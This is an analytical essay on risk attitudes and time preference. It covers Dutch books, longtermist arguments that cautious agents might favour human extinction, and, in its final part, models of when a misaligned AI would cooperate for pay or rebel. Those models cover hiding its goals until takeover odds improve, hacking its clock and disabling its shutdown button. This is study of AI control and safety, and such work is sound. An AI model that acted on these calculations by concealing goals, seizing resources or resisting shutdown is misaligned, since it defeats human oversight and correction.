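A trader with unlimited time and money can guarantee a loss even for an agent that maximises expected utility, if the agent's utility has no upper bound. Vann McGee used this result in *An Airtight Dutch Book* (1999) to argue for bounded utility. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. In a simple example, someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads. Before the first flip, the trader offers the agent an endless list of bets, with stakes in units of utility.

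| Bet | Agent loses | Agent wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first head is on flip 1 | 3 if it is on flip 2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 4 if the first head is on flip 2 | 9 if it is on flip 3 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 10 if the first head is on flip 3 | 21 if it is on flip 4 | 1/16 |

Each later bet's possible loss is one unit more than the previous bet would win in the same case, and its possible win is one unit more than twice its possible loss. Every bet has a positive expected gain, so the agent accepts them all. But together the bets lose the agent exactly one unit, wherever the first head falls. For example, the agent wins 3 and loses 4 if the first head is on flip 2, and wins 9 and loses 10 if it is on flip 3.

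An agent doesn't have to like risk to fall into this trap. The stakes are in utility, so the bookmaker can make the same offers to someone with u(w) = √w by using larger sums of money. Patience doesn't matter either, since all the bets can settle on the same day. An upper bound on utility would protect the agent. If no bet could yield more than 1,000 units of utility, for example, the bookmaker would have to stop after eight bets.

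Taking any finite number of the bets is reasonable by the agent's own standard. Someone who takes the first ten has a 1 in 2,048 chance of winning 3,069 units and otherwise loses one, for an expected gain of about half a unit. The expected gain rises slightly with each further bet and drops to −1 only if the agent takes them all. So even an agent that could bind itself to a plan would have no best number of bets to accept, as in the endless game of double or nothing.

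Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne do not consider this agent irrational, because, like Eve, it is only unable to bind itself. Dougherty doubts that puzzles about infinity support a general lesson of this kind, and the same doubt applies to McGee's conclusion. No bookmaker could complete an endless list of bets, and bounding utility would lead to the problems of timidity that Beckstead and Thomas describe.

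## What do different risk attitudes recommend when a very long future is at stake?

In a game of double or nothing, the worst possible outcome is that the agent's future ends. A very long human future could be worse than extinction if most of the people in it suffered. Survival is then a gamble that a cautious agent may not want to take. To isolate the effect of the agent's attitude to risk, we can assume it has no pure time preference, so that a life a million years from now counts as much as a life today.

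### Survival as a gamble

Suppose that if humanity survives, its future will be worth +100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4, and that extinction is worth 0. Buchak's theory weights the better outcomes by a function r of their probability, so under this theory survival is worth −100 + 200 × r(0.6).

| Attitude to risk | r(p) | Value of survival | Chance of a good future above which the agent prefers survival |
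|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | p² | −28 | 71% |
| Risk-neutral | p | +20 | 50% |
| Risk-seeking | √p | +55 | 25% |

The cautious agent prefers extinction, and the risk-seeker favours survival most strongly. Risk-seeking therefore doesn't always endanger a future that the agent values, but it does when the safe option is good. If offered a guaranteed future worth 50, the risk-seeker would choose the gamble instead, while the other two agents would take the guarantee.

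### Pettigrew's argument for extinction

Longtermists think the most urgent global priorities are to ensure a long future for humanity and to improve the lives in it. Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that these values, combined with even moderate risk aversion, can support hastening extinction.

A theory of which outcomes are best doesn't settle how to choose when we are unsure what our actions will lead to. Longtermists usually maximise expected value, but Pettigrew agrees with Buchak that many attitudes to risk are rational. Preventing extinction makes both a long happy future and a long miserable one more likely. A risk-averse agent may give more weight to the added chance of misery than to a larger added chance of happiness.

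Pettigrew illustrates this with four possible futures. The unit of value is one year of an extremely happy life. Both long futures last a billion years, with 10 billion people alive at any time. The last two columns show the weight that a cautious agent and a risk-seeker give each future.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight if r(p) = p^1.5 | Weight if r(p) = √p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00000003 | 0.003 |
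| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 99% | 0.985 | 0.992 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 0.00000015 | 0.00000005 |

The long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but the cautious agent gives the miserable one almost five times as much weight as the happy one. This agent isn't extremely cautious, since it values a 50% chance of 100 units at about 35 units.

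Suppose a donor can lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, which raises the probabilities of the other three futures in proportion. The donation adds about a billion happy years in expectation, while saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years of life. But the cautious agent considers the donation as bad as losing about 9 million happy years, and would rather give to a charity that works towards a painless end for humanity. The risk-seeker values the donation at about 160 billion happy years. With r(p) = p^k, an agent prefers extinction once k exceeds about 1.41.

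Pettigrew finds that for k of 1.5 or more, the result holds whatever the current probability of extinction. The result is less secure if a happy future contains goods, such as art and science, that have no counterpart in a miserable one. If these goods made the happy future three times as valuable, the agent with k = 1.5 would again choose to prevent extinction. At k = 1.6, the happy future would have to be about nine times as valuable.

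The result also depends heavily on the chance of a long miserable future, which is little more than a guess. k would have to exceed about 1.94 if that chance were 1 in 100 million, and 200 if it were 1 in a billion. The second threshold is so much higher because preventing extinction also makes the middling future more likely, and at those odds that gain would outweigh the added risk of misery. Pettigrew doesn't advise anyone to redirect their donations, and admits to not knowing what overall conclusion to draw.

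### Choosing for other people

So far the argument applies only to agents who are themselves risk-averse. Pettigrew thinks it may extend to everyone, because a person choosing for others should use an attitude to risk that reflects theirs.

In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) defends a principle of this kind. Someone choosing between a safe career in law and a small chance of success in music can reasonably favour either, so anyone choosing for her should not impose their own attitude to risk. If they don't know hers, Buchak thinks they should presume that she would take a risk only if every reasonable person would. Since we don't know the risk attitudes of future people, Buchak concludes that we should accept large costs to reduce even a fairly small risk of climate disaster.

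Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports Buchak's view that caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. That corresponds to a k of about 2.6, which is more than enough to favour extinction in Pettigrew's model. Repetition can't moderate this caution as it does with small bets, because humanity has only one future.

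Pettigrew supports a weaker principle with the example of eight hikers roped together. If the leader falls on the next section, they will all be seriously injured. She can't consult the others, but she knows that they all have the same desire to reach the summit and the same fear of injury, and that three would descend while five would go on. Pettigrew thinks she should descend, so the more cautious members' attitudes must count for more.

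Unlike Buchak, Pettigrew doesn't think a one-in-a-million chance that someone would refuse a risk is enough reason to refuse it for them. A government may also build nuclear power stations even if some reasonable people are too cautious to want them. The principle covers only choices that might harm someone, so a risk-seeker may still book an unpredictable holiday for a cautious friend if even the worst outcome is a good holiday. However, most people are risk-averse, and Pettigrew expects future people to be risk-averse too. Their combined attitude might then favour extinction, and a risk-seeker choosing for them would have to adopt that attitude.

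Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, suggest a different reason why the leader in the hiking case should descend. She may have a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. Such a duty would allow a doctor to perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has consented, even if the doctor doesn't know the patient's attitude to risk. Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid the operation, because the patient might be very cautious.

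This is the more natural explanation, but it may not make survival easier to defend. Nobody in a long miserable future would have consented to the risk of it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh use the duty only to explain people's intuitions and don't claim that we have it.

### Respecting people or maximising welfare

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also question why other people's risk attitudes should count. If a person's risk attitude is only her judgement about how to pursue her goals, someone who wants to promote her welfare has little reason to adopt it, unless they are her legal proxy or elected representative. If it reflects her interests, respecting it can conflict with impartiality.

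Mogensen gives a similar example using Allais's lotteries. Afryea and Beom-seok both prefer a certain $1 million to Allais's risky alternative. They also both prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Someone will draw one of a hundred tickets, and we must choose a policy for them both.

| Ticket drawn | Policy 1: Afryea / Beom-seok | Policy 2: Afryea / Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
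| 1–89 | $1m / nothing | $1m / nothing |
| 90–99 | $1m / $5m | $5m / $1m |
| 100 | $1m / nothing | nothing / $1m |

Both people prefer Policy 1. But whichever ticket is drawn, the policies pay out the same two sums and differ only in who gets which. If money benefits both people equally, total welfare is the same under either policy, so an agent who cares only about outcomes should be indifferent between them. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that people's risk preferences probably don't reflect their best interests, at least if those preferences follow Buchak's theory.

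Mogensen, by contrast, argues that if we owe it to people to respect their attitudes to risk, we should surely choose Policy 1. Respecting those attitudes would mean working out how good each policy is for each person, using that person's own attitude, and only then combining the results. Pettigrew's procedure, which leads to extinction, instead adds up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then applies a single attitude to the total.

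In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew replies to a draft of Mogensen's paper that we need to justify our attitude to risk to the people affected, but not necessarily the choice that results from it. Pettigrew compares this with choosing for two people who have the same evidence but reasonably disagree about whether the stock market will rise. Utilitarianism doesn't settle which probabilities to use, so we might look for ones we can justify to both, while still measuring outcomes by total welfare.

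Mogensen answers that a duty to use a justifiable attitude must come from something other than the pursuit of good outcomes. If no risk attitude is better than the others as a means to the good, someone who cares only about the good has no reason to favour other people's attitudes. The defence would also be unconvincing to Afryea and Beom-seok. Policy 2 maximises total welfare under every risk attitude, so someone who chose it could hardly claim to have been guided by theirs. This reply seems strong, and it weakens Pettigrew's case that everyone should favour extinction. But the original argument still applies to a longtermist who is personally risk-averse.

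### People who may never exist

A further difficulty is that our choices affect who will exist and what attitudes to risk they will have. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a woman deciding when to have a child. If she has one in her turbulent twenties, the child will be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life, and will grow up cautious. If she waits until her thirties, she will have a different child, who is certain to have a satisfactory life but will grow up to love risk. Whichever she chooses, her child's attitude to risk will favour the other option, because the cautious child's attitude favours waiting and the risk-loving child's favours having a child earlier.

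A prospective parent could judge each option by the risk attitude of the child who would exist if she took it. Suppose she must choose between raising a cautious child in a suburb and a bold child in a city. Each child would face an even gamble between a happy and an unhappy life, but life in the suburb would be slightly better whether it turned out happy or unhappy. This rule still favours the city, because the bold child values the gamble more. By the same reasoning, a government could make a dangerous policy more acceptable by raising a generation of risk-seekers.

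Mogensen's own procedure also fails here. Calculating how good a gamble is for Afryea requires knowing her welfare in every outcome, and she has no welfare level in outcomes where she never exists. Some philosophers would set it at zero, but Mogensen finds this as incredible as giving logic a temperature. We could count only the people who are certain to exist, but then respect for risk attitudes would have almost no bearing on the distant future.

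Another option is to evaluate each possible population separately and then combine the results using Buchak's weights. In an example from Mogensen, this procedure values a gamble at 6.67. Adding one person with a life worth living to one of the gamble's three outcomes, and changing nothing else, lowers the value to 4.56. After the addition, two of the outcomes contain the same people, so the procedure groups them together and applies the deduction for risk differently.

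### Improving the future instead of ending it

Even someone who accepts the cautious attitude needn't work towards extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that such a person can reduce the risk of a miserable future directly, for example by working against permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. In the example with values of +100 and −100, suppose the agent with r(p) = p² can cut the chance of misery by 10 percentage points. Shifting that probability to extinction raises the value of the gamble from −28 to −15, while shifting it to the happy future raises the value to −2. The second change is better whatever the agent's attitude to risk.

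Pettigrew considers a version of this reply in which both charities also spend some of their money on making any future better. The agent with k = 1.5 then soon favors preventing extinction again, but an agent with k = 2 may not. These results depend heavily on how effective each kind of work is. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully, since a voluntary movement would need everyone to stop having children. The more realistic means, such as war or runaway climate change, would probably also make a long miserable future more likely.

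Buchak's theory also has a strange consequence. Suppose any civilisation has a 70% chance of becoming a utopia worth +100 and a 30% chance of becoming a dystopia worth −100. An agent with r(p) = p² values this gamble at −2, so it would rather no civilisation existed. Humanity can either go extinct now, leaving another planet to develop a civilisation, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting it prevent that civilisation before going extinct.

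Going extinct now leaves one unwanted gamble running, which the agent values at −2. Waiting gives an even chance of stopping that gamble, but the agent values waiting at −15.5. This is because waiting adds a middle outcome, in which both planets are empty, that reduces the weight on utopia from 0.49 to 0.12 but the weight on dystopia only from 0.51 to 0.28. The agent prefers nothing to the gamble, but prefers the gamble to an even chance of either. These preferences violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Buchak rejects that axiom, but it is hard to see what the agent gains by violating it.

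### How hazard limits the stakes

A long future can dominate a decision only if humanity has a reasonable chance of reaching it. David Thorstad uses a simple model in *High risk, low reward* to show how much this matters. Suppose every century is worth v, and humanity faces a constant risk h of extinction in each one. The expected value of the future is

v × [(1 − h) + (1 − h)² + (1 − h)³ + …] = v(1 − h)/h.

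This is worth 4 centuries if the risk per century is 20% and 999 if it is 0.1%. A risk of h per century acts as a discount factor of 1 − h per century.

Now suppose someone can reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, leaving later risks as they are. The chance of surviving the century rises from 1 − h to 1 − h + fh, so the expected value of the future grows by

[fh/(1 − h)] × [v(1 − h)/h] = fv.

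Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one extra century, whether the risk was 20% or 0.1%. High risk makes the threat more urgent, but it also means humanity probably won't last long after surviving it.

Thorstad assumes risk neutrality, but we can add Buchak's risk weights to the model. If the risk function is r(p) = p^k and h is the risk in each century, an agent gives the chance of surviving i centuries a weight of (1 − h)^(ki), as if it faced k centuries of risk in every century.

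| Risk per century | Value of the future if r(p) = p² | Risk-neutral value | Value if r(p) = √p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 centuries | 4 centuries | 8.5 centuries |
| 0.1% | 499 centuries | 999 centuries | 1,998 centuries |

The three agents value the future very differently but nearly agree on the value of reducing the risk of extinction this century. If that risk is 20%, halving it is worth 0.47, 0.50 and 0.51 centuries to them, respectively. Caution gives an agent a reason to prefer extinction only when the future might be bad.

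Reducing this century's risk is worth more if later centuries will be better than this one. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from now, a 10% reduction in this century's risk is worth 4.5 of today's centuries at a constant risk of 20% per century, and almost 50,000 at 0.2%. Reducing risk now is also worth more if humanity is passing through a brief dangerous period. If the risk is 20% in each of the next two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, the expected future is worth about 641 centuries, and halving this century's risk is worth about 80. Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a fall in risk is weak.

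Pettigrew's model also depends on the risk of extinction falling over time. The model sets this century's risk at 1%, but a constant risk would have to be about one in a million per century to give humanity even a 1 in 100,000 chance of lasting a billion years. If the two long futures lasted only 10 million years and the middling future kept its value, the agent would prefer extinction only if k were above 200.

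### Taking the long view of smaller risks

A long future can also make a cautious agent bolder. In *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, Stefánsson considers a social planner with r(p) = p² who can take Samuelson's bet in units of welfare, with an even chance of losing one unit or gaining two. The planner refuses a single such bet.

Now suppose the planner also considers society's other risks. Expected total welfare is 100, but the total could be as low as −5 or as high as 205. Adding the gamble raises the value of this uncertain future from 62.0 to 62.3, so the planner accepts. Losing the gamble no longer means ending up with one of the worst totals, because whether that happens depends mostly on the other risks. The planner would still refuse the gamble if it were certain of a total of 100 without it.

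Society must also be able to stop a policy that turns out badly, because a small loss that every later generation suffers adds up to a large one. Stefánsson's cautionary example is Sweden, which opened state-funded schooling to private providers in the 1990s. Most experts now think this did harm, but the providers lobby to keep the system.

A planner with a longer view is more careful about extinction, the extreme case of a loss that society can't undo. Suppose the planner can take a gamble with equal chances of gaining two units and causing extinction, which would end its chance to take later gambles. If it expects only two more ordinary gambles, it would refuse those anyway, so it has nothing to lose and accepts. If it expects a hundred, they are together worth about 41.5, and accepting would leave it with a prospect worth about 11, so it refuses. A patient agent declines to stake its future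 on a fixed prize for the same reason. This reasoning applies only if the planner expects the future to be good.

### Rationality and morality

Pettigrew argues, in part, that agents who are themselves risk-averse can rationally prefer extinction. This verdict does not depend on Buchak's theory, although the example of the two planets gives a critic some reason to blame it. An expected-utility maximiser can reach the same verdict by applying a concave function to the total value of the future. With φ(U) = −e^(−aU), it prefers extinction to the gamble between +100 and −100 whenever a is above about 0.004. Because this agent obeys the independence axiom, it would also prefer an even chance of stopping an unwanted gamble to letting the gamble continue.

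The argument that everyone should favour extinction is about morality. Buchak's principle, the puzzles about future people and Mogensen's objections all concern what we owe to others. An agent that gambled only with its own future could ignore all three. If Buchak is right, a risk-seeking agent that gambles with other people's future acts wrongly, but its preferences may still be coherent.

Discounting shrinks the good and the bad future by the same factor, so patience alone doesn't determine whether the cautious agent prefers extinction. Patience matters when ending the future would also harm people alive now. Suppose that harm is 5 units. With no discounting, the agent with r(p) = p² values the gamble on humanity's future at −28, so it would accept the harm to avoid the gamble. If it gave the future only a tenth of the weight, it would value the gamble at −2.8 and let humanity continue.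 In this example, the agent chooses extinction when it is both extremely cautious and very patient.

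## How do risk attitude and patience together affect whether an AI would cooperate with people?

An AI whose goals differ from the ones its developers intended may one day have to choose between trying to seize resources, which could fail, and cooperating with people for a smaller but more dependable reward. Its attitudes to risk and time both affect which it prefers, and people can influence the choice by changing what they offer.

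### Escape or reward

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources, because resources help with most goals. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, replies that this is less alarming when an AI is unsure whether it could defeat humanity, because such an AI is less likely to win a conflict and has less reason to start one. If developers can't make reliably safe AIs, Shulman suggests building AIs whose demand for resources is easy to satisfy, and credibly committing to treat them well enough that successful aggression would gain them little more than cooperation.

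In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint research, Salamon gives the example of an AI confined to a box. The AI thinks that if it tries to escape, it has an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance of being caught and shut down. If it cooperates, people will give it a reward. If shutdown has zero utility, the AI should try to escape only if 0.8 times the utility of taking over the universe exceeds the utility of the reward.

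Whether a modest reward is enough to get an AI to cooperate depends on how quickly its utility levels off as it gains resources. Salamon considers an AI that wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe has room for that many, the AI prefers a trillionth for certain to a 10% chance of the whole universe. If it needs the whole universe to fit them, it prefers the 10% chance. If the maximum is far more than the universe could hold, the AI may care mostly about a tiny chance that unknown physics would give it access to vastly more resources. Salamon thinks even this AI might be fairly risk-averse about resources, because owning more of the universe would not improve its physics experiments in proportion.

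Shulman, in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, claims that very different utility functions lead to risk aversion about resources, apart from a narrow class of exceptions. This seems optimistic, because an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, and can make them in proportion to its resources, is risk-neutral about resources unless exotic physics dominates its calculations. But Shulman also proposes that designers could make AIs more risk-averse, and this proposal doesn't depend on which attitudes arise naturally.

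Salamon points out that the AI can't be certain of its reward, because people might break their promise or society might become too unstable for them to keep it. Salamon also notes that there may be no deal an AI would accept once it is so powerful that it is more likely to escape than to receive the reward.

### Steep discounting as a second safeguard

Salamon also suggests making an AI so impatient that it cares too much about the next second's reward to plan an escape that takes several seconds. But time is hard to specify. If the AI measures time with a clock, it can hack the clock. If its designers give it a more robust notion of time, it may devote itself to inventing a time machine to return to a moment when its rewards count for more.

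Even with a reliable clock, this safeguard works only against slow escapes. Suppose a reward loses half its weight every second it is delayed, and an escape takes a minute and works 80% of the time. A risk-neutral AI would still try to escape if the universe were worth more than about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ times the reward on offer, which it might well be. If the escape took an hour, the universe would have to be worth more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times the reward. An AI this impatient would also ignore later punishment, so it would seize whatever it could get immediately.

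### What it would cost to pay an AI

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) develops the idea in detail, proposing that developers train AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, and pay them for cooperating. It recommends constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), with u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw) as before. Here w is the AI's net worth plus the discounted value of its future payments, so the AI discounts those payments before applying the utility function.

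The AI doesn't have to want money for its own sake, because it can spend it on whatever it values. This is also why Forethought would pay in real resources instead of points that developers control. An AI that is risk-averse about points could still be risk-neutral about paperclips, and rebel to get more of them.

Suppose a rebellion succeeds with probability q and brings vast wealth, while failure leaves the AI with nothing. If the AI cooperates, it thinks that people will pay it x with probability p and otherwise pay nothing. Its utility can't exceed 1, so the vast wealth is worth almost exactly 1, and the AI cooperates if

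p × (1 − e^(−αx)) > q, which means x > (1/α) × ln[p/(p − q)].

Suppose an AI has a risk-aversion coefficient of α = 0.01 per dollar, a 50% chance of rebelling successfully, and a 51% chance of being paid if it cooperates. It would cooperate for about $394, which is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day at a discount rate of 10% a year. With the same odds, a risk-neutral AI would demand 98% of everything it could win by rebelling.

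The price of cooperation is inversely proportional to α, so people could still afford to pay AIs that are much less cautious. With α = 0.000001, an AI is close to risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000, but it would still cooperate for about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day. Forethought thinks a day of superintelligent labour would be worth much more than that.

An AI can also be too cautious to cooperate. Suppose it could steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With α = 0.01 it cooperates, but with α above about 0.07 it steals.

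People could also pay for partial cooperation. Suppose finishing a useful piece of safety research would reduce the AI's chance of successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe to do the work honestly, while the AI with α = 0.01 would want $1.99.

Forethought advises developers to pay an AI tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum, because they may misjudge its risk aversion or its trust in them, and because it may deserve fair pay. Developers should also pay every running copy separately, because each copy might care only about its own share, though it might instead be satisfied if any copy received the money.

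### How the price changes with risk attitude and patience

Now suppose a rebellion would succeed with probability 0.1 and payment would arrive with probability 0.99. The table shows the smallest immediate payment that would secure cooperation. "Everything" means all the resources a successful rebellion would bring.

| Attitude to risk about resources | Gains from rebellion arrive now | Gains arrive in 20 years, discounted at 10% a year |
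|---|---|---|
| CARA, α = 0.01 | $11 | $11 |
| Risk-averse, u = √w | 1% of everything | 0.15% of everything |
| Risk-neutral, u = w | 10% of everything | 1.5% of everything |
| Risk-seeking, u = w² | 32% of everything | 4.7% of everything |

Discounting the gains for twenty years divides their value by about 6.7. This reduces the last three prices by the same factor but hardly changes the CARA agent's price, because even a seventh of a vast fortune gives that agent almost its maximum utility. Impatience lowers the price in this model, but risk aversion can change it by an order of magnitude.

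The figures depend partly on where discounting enters the calculation. If the AI discounted future utility instead of future wealth, the 20-year price would be about 12% of everything for the risk-seeker and $1.50 for the CARA agent. The risk-neutral agent's price would still be 1.5% of everything.

Risk aversion alone doesn't make an AI willing to cooperate in exchange for a small amount of resources. The square-root agent is risk-averse about resources, but it still wants 1% of all of them because its utility has no upper bound. The CARA agent would accept far less because its utility does have an upper bound, which makes it timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense.

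### When patience makes an AI cheaper to pay

Impatience lowers the prices in the table because the payment comes immediately and the gains from rebellion come later. If people pay later, impatience can raise the price. Forethought suggests delaying payment for work that is hard to evaluate, such as AI safety research, until people can judge its quality. If payment is five years away, the $394 offer has to rise to about $633 for an AI that discounts at 10% a year, and to about $3,000 for one that discounts at 50% a year.

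The same is true of a regular wage. The daily wage equivalent to $394 is about 1 cent for an AI that discounts at 1% a year and about 44 cents for one that discounts at 50%. At the same wage, the more patient AI has more to lose from a failed rebellion because it cares about many more years of future wages.

However, a patient AI also has more reason to worry that its arrangement with people won't last. Suppose it doesn't discount at all, earns $10 a day, and faces a 5% chance per year that people will permanently stop paying it. Rebelling could secure its distant future, but that would add little utility. With α = 0.01, the first $400 provides 98% of all the utility it could ever get, and it will almost certainly earn that much in the next forty days. Its expected utility from continuing to work is 0.9986, so it rebels only if its chance of success is higher than that.

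A risk-neutral AI with the same patience values its future wages at $73,000, so it would give them up for a one-in-a-million chance of anything over $73 billion. Because the CARA agent's utility has a ceiling, the agent behaves as if only the near future mattered, even though it has no pure time preference. This holds only if the agent can keep or spend what it has already earned. If people could later confiscate its savings or undo everything it had bought, it would still have a reason to seek lasting control.

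### AIs that expect to win

No payment can secure cooperation once the AI thinks rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as people are to pay. If people are 99% likely to pay, the agent with α = 0.01 requires about $460 to cooperate when its rebellion has a 98% chance of success, and about $690 when the chance is 98.9%. At 99%, no sum is enough. Making the AI more risk-averse lowers the payment it requires but doesn't change this limit.

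Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs might rebel for this reason. It replies that less powerful AIs will probably come first, perhaps as the same system at an earlier stage of training. These weaker AIs would know that an apparent opportunity might be a test and that people might be monitoring them. Developers could build a record of paying them reliably, then pay them to reveal their goals or to help make later AIs safe.

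This is a reasonable case for paying weaker AIs, but the plan's success would depend on what those AIs achieve before stronger ones arrive. An AI that cooperates today may also rebel later, when its chances are better, so people would have to make good use of the time they gain from the payments.

An outsider could also try to hire the AI to work against its developers. Risk aversion helps the developers here, because the AI cares more about how credible an offer is than how large it is. The agent with α = 0.01 prefers a 51% chance of $394 from its developer to a 50% chance of the whole universe from someone else.

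### Rebelling to prevent a catastrophe

A CARA agent's utility has an upper bound but no lower bound, so the agent cares enormously about avoiding terrible outcomes and might seize control to prevent them. Forethought illustrates this with an AI that likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. The AI can spend one dollar to make a blue paperclip or prevent a red one, and its coefficient of risk aversion, α, is 0.01 per paperclip. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

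Suppose there is a 20% chance that 2,000 red paperclips will appear. A successful rebellion would prevent this, and a payment of $394 would let the AI offset some of the damage by making blue paperclips. As before, a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and the chance of payment is 51%.

| Choice | Chance of catastrophe without payment | Chance of catastrophe with payment |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel | 10% | 0% |
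| Cooperate | 9.8% | 10.2% |

The AI prefers to cooperate even though cooperating doubles the overall chance of catastrophe. The extra 394 blue paperclips offset about 98% of the disutility of a catastrophe, so the AI mainly wants to avoid the outcome where a catastrophe happens and it isn't paid. It would rather have a slightly higher chance of being paid if a catastrophe happens than a slightly lower chance of catastrophe.

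This reply works only if the AI expects to be able to use its payment during the catastrophe. If it thought it had a 40% chance of being able to, cooperating would leave a 12% chance of a catastrophe that the payment doesn't soften, and the AI would rebel whatever people offered. This seems a serious weakness, because a war or an economic collapse could easily stop payments or make them useless.

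Forethought recognises a related problem with obedience. An AI that is 90% confident that it would receive and spend its pay if a catastrophe happened will tolerate instructions that make catastrophe up to about ten times as likely. But if the risk was tiny, a useful instruction might increase it a thousandfold, and the AI would need to be more than 99.9% confident to tolerate that. An AI that cared only about human welfare might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate, like the cautious longtermist in Pettigrew's argument. Forethought therefore advises developers not to combine CARA with the unconstrained pursuit of welfare.

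### Rebelling to make the future more predictable

Cooperation may not be a safe choice for an AI that cares about more than its pay. Spending a few dollars on paperclips could slightly change where people go and whom they meet. This could eventually change which people exist and how many paperclips they make. An AI that controlled the world could remove much of this uncertainty.

Forethought calculates that uncertainty about the future barely changes how much an AI must be paid to cooperate. In its example, a successful rebellion brings 1,000 paperclips. Without the uncertainty, the AI cooperates for enough money to make 392.95 paperclips. If the uncertainty affects every outcome except a successful rebellion, 393.18 paperclips are enough, however great the uncertainty is. An AI that rebels and fails faces the same unpredictable future with no payment to protect it, so uncertainty also makes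 rebelling less attractive.

The calculation assumes that the future is equally uncertain after cooperation and after a failed rebellion. Suppose the AI instead regarded the uncertainty after cooperating as worse. If rebellion had a 50% chance of success and payment had a 51% chance of arriving, a difference equivalent to just over $2 would mean that no payment was enough. With a 10% chance of success and a 99% chance of payment, the difference would have to be about $450. Making payment much more likely than successful rebellion therefore protects better against an error in this assumption than adding a few cents to the offer.

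### Would it be better if AIs took risks?

Some critics argue that people should prefer risk-seeking AIs because such AIs would reveal unintended goals earlier. A cautious AI with unintended goals might do nothing suspicious until it was almost sure that it could take over. A risk-seeking one might attempt a takeover that was very likely to fail, which could alert people to the danger while they still had time to respond.

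The payment model gives this argument some support. Suppose people offer the AI 1% of everything and it thinks it has a 99% chance of being paid. The risk-seeker with u = w² rebels if its chance of success is above about 1 in 10,000, while a risk-neutral AI rebels only if its chance is above about 1 in 100. A failed attempt might also convince governments more easily than evidence developers obtained through a deal.

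But a takeover attempt that went far enough to be convincing would probably have had a better than 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Even at those odds, a thousand independent attempts would have almost a 10% chance of producing at least one successful takeover. Developers could also get evidence from a cautious AI more safely by giving it money it could spend without penalty, instructing it to donate the money to a particular charity, and seeing whether it obeyed. People might dismiss this evidence, but they might also dismiss a failed takeover as a malfunction at one company.

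The argument for risk-seeking AIs also leaves out patience. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of taking over now, or a 50% chance if it hides its goals for five years. The prize is the same in both cases, so if the AI discounts utility, its attitude to risk doesn't affect whether it prefers to act now or wait. If δ is its yearly discount factor, it waits when 0.5 × δ⁵ is greater than 0.01, which means δ is above about 0.46. A patient, risk-seeking AI would therefore hide its goals. An AI is more likely to reveal itself early if it is impatient, or if it expects developers to replace or retrain it before its chances improve.

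In this model, cooperation is hardest to secure from an AI that is both patient and risk-seeking, at least when the gains from rebellion come later than the payment. Such an AI demands a large share of the resources and is willing to wait for a better opportunity.

### Patience and the shutdown button

Developers also want an AI to let them shut it down. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves that, under certain conditions, more patient agents are willing to give up more to influence whether people press their shutdown button. An agent might do this to avoid being shut down, or to get shut down if it would rather not continue.

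A simple case shows why patience matters. Suppose an agent gets one unit of utility in every period after this one for as long as it runs, so its future is worth δ/(1 − δ). There is a 50% chance that people will shut it down before the next period, leaving it with nothing. It can disable the shutdown button with certainty by giving up some utility now. The table shows the most utility it would give up if it is risk-neutral about its lifetime utility U, or if it applies the curve −e^(−0.1U) or e^(0.1U) to U.

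| Discount factor δ | Risk-averse agent | Risk-neutral agent | Risk-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 92 | 49.5 | 6.9 |
| 0.999 | 992 | 499.5 | 6.9 |

Each agent gives up more to disable the shutdown button as it becomes more patient, although the amount soon levels off for the risk-seeking agent. The risk-averse agent gives up the most because disabling the button works like insurance against the gamble of leaving it alone. This reverses the payment model, where rebellion was the gamble and cooperation was the safer choice. Making an AI risk-averse could therefore make it more determined to resist shutdown if it had a reliable way to do so.

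Developers could change this by letting the agent keep something after shutdown. Suppose δ = 0.99 and shutdown leaves the agent with a payment worth 30 units. The agent now loses nothing if it tampers with the button successfully, but if people catch it, it loses the payment and is left with nothing. The risk-averse agent tampers only if it is more than 97.5% sure of success, while the risk-neutral agent requires 65% and the risk-seeker only slightly more than 50%.

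## Can a joint rule on risk and time be specified for an artificial agent?

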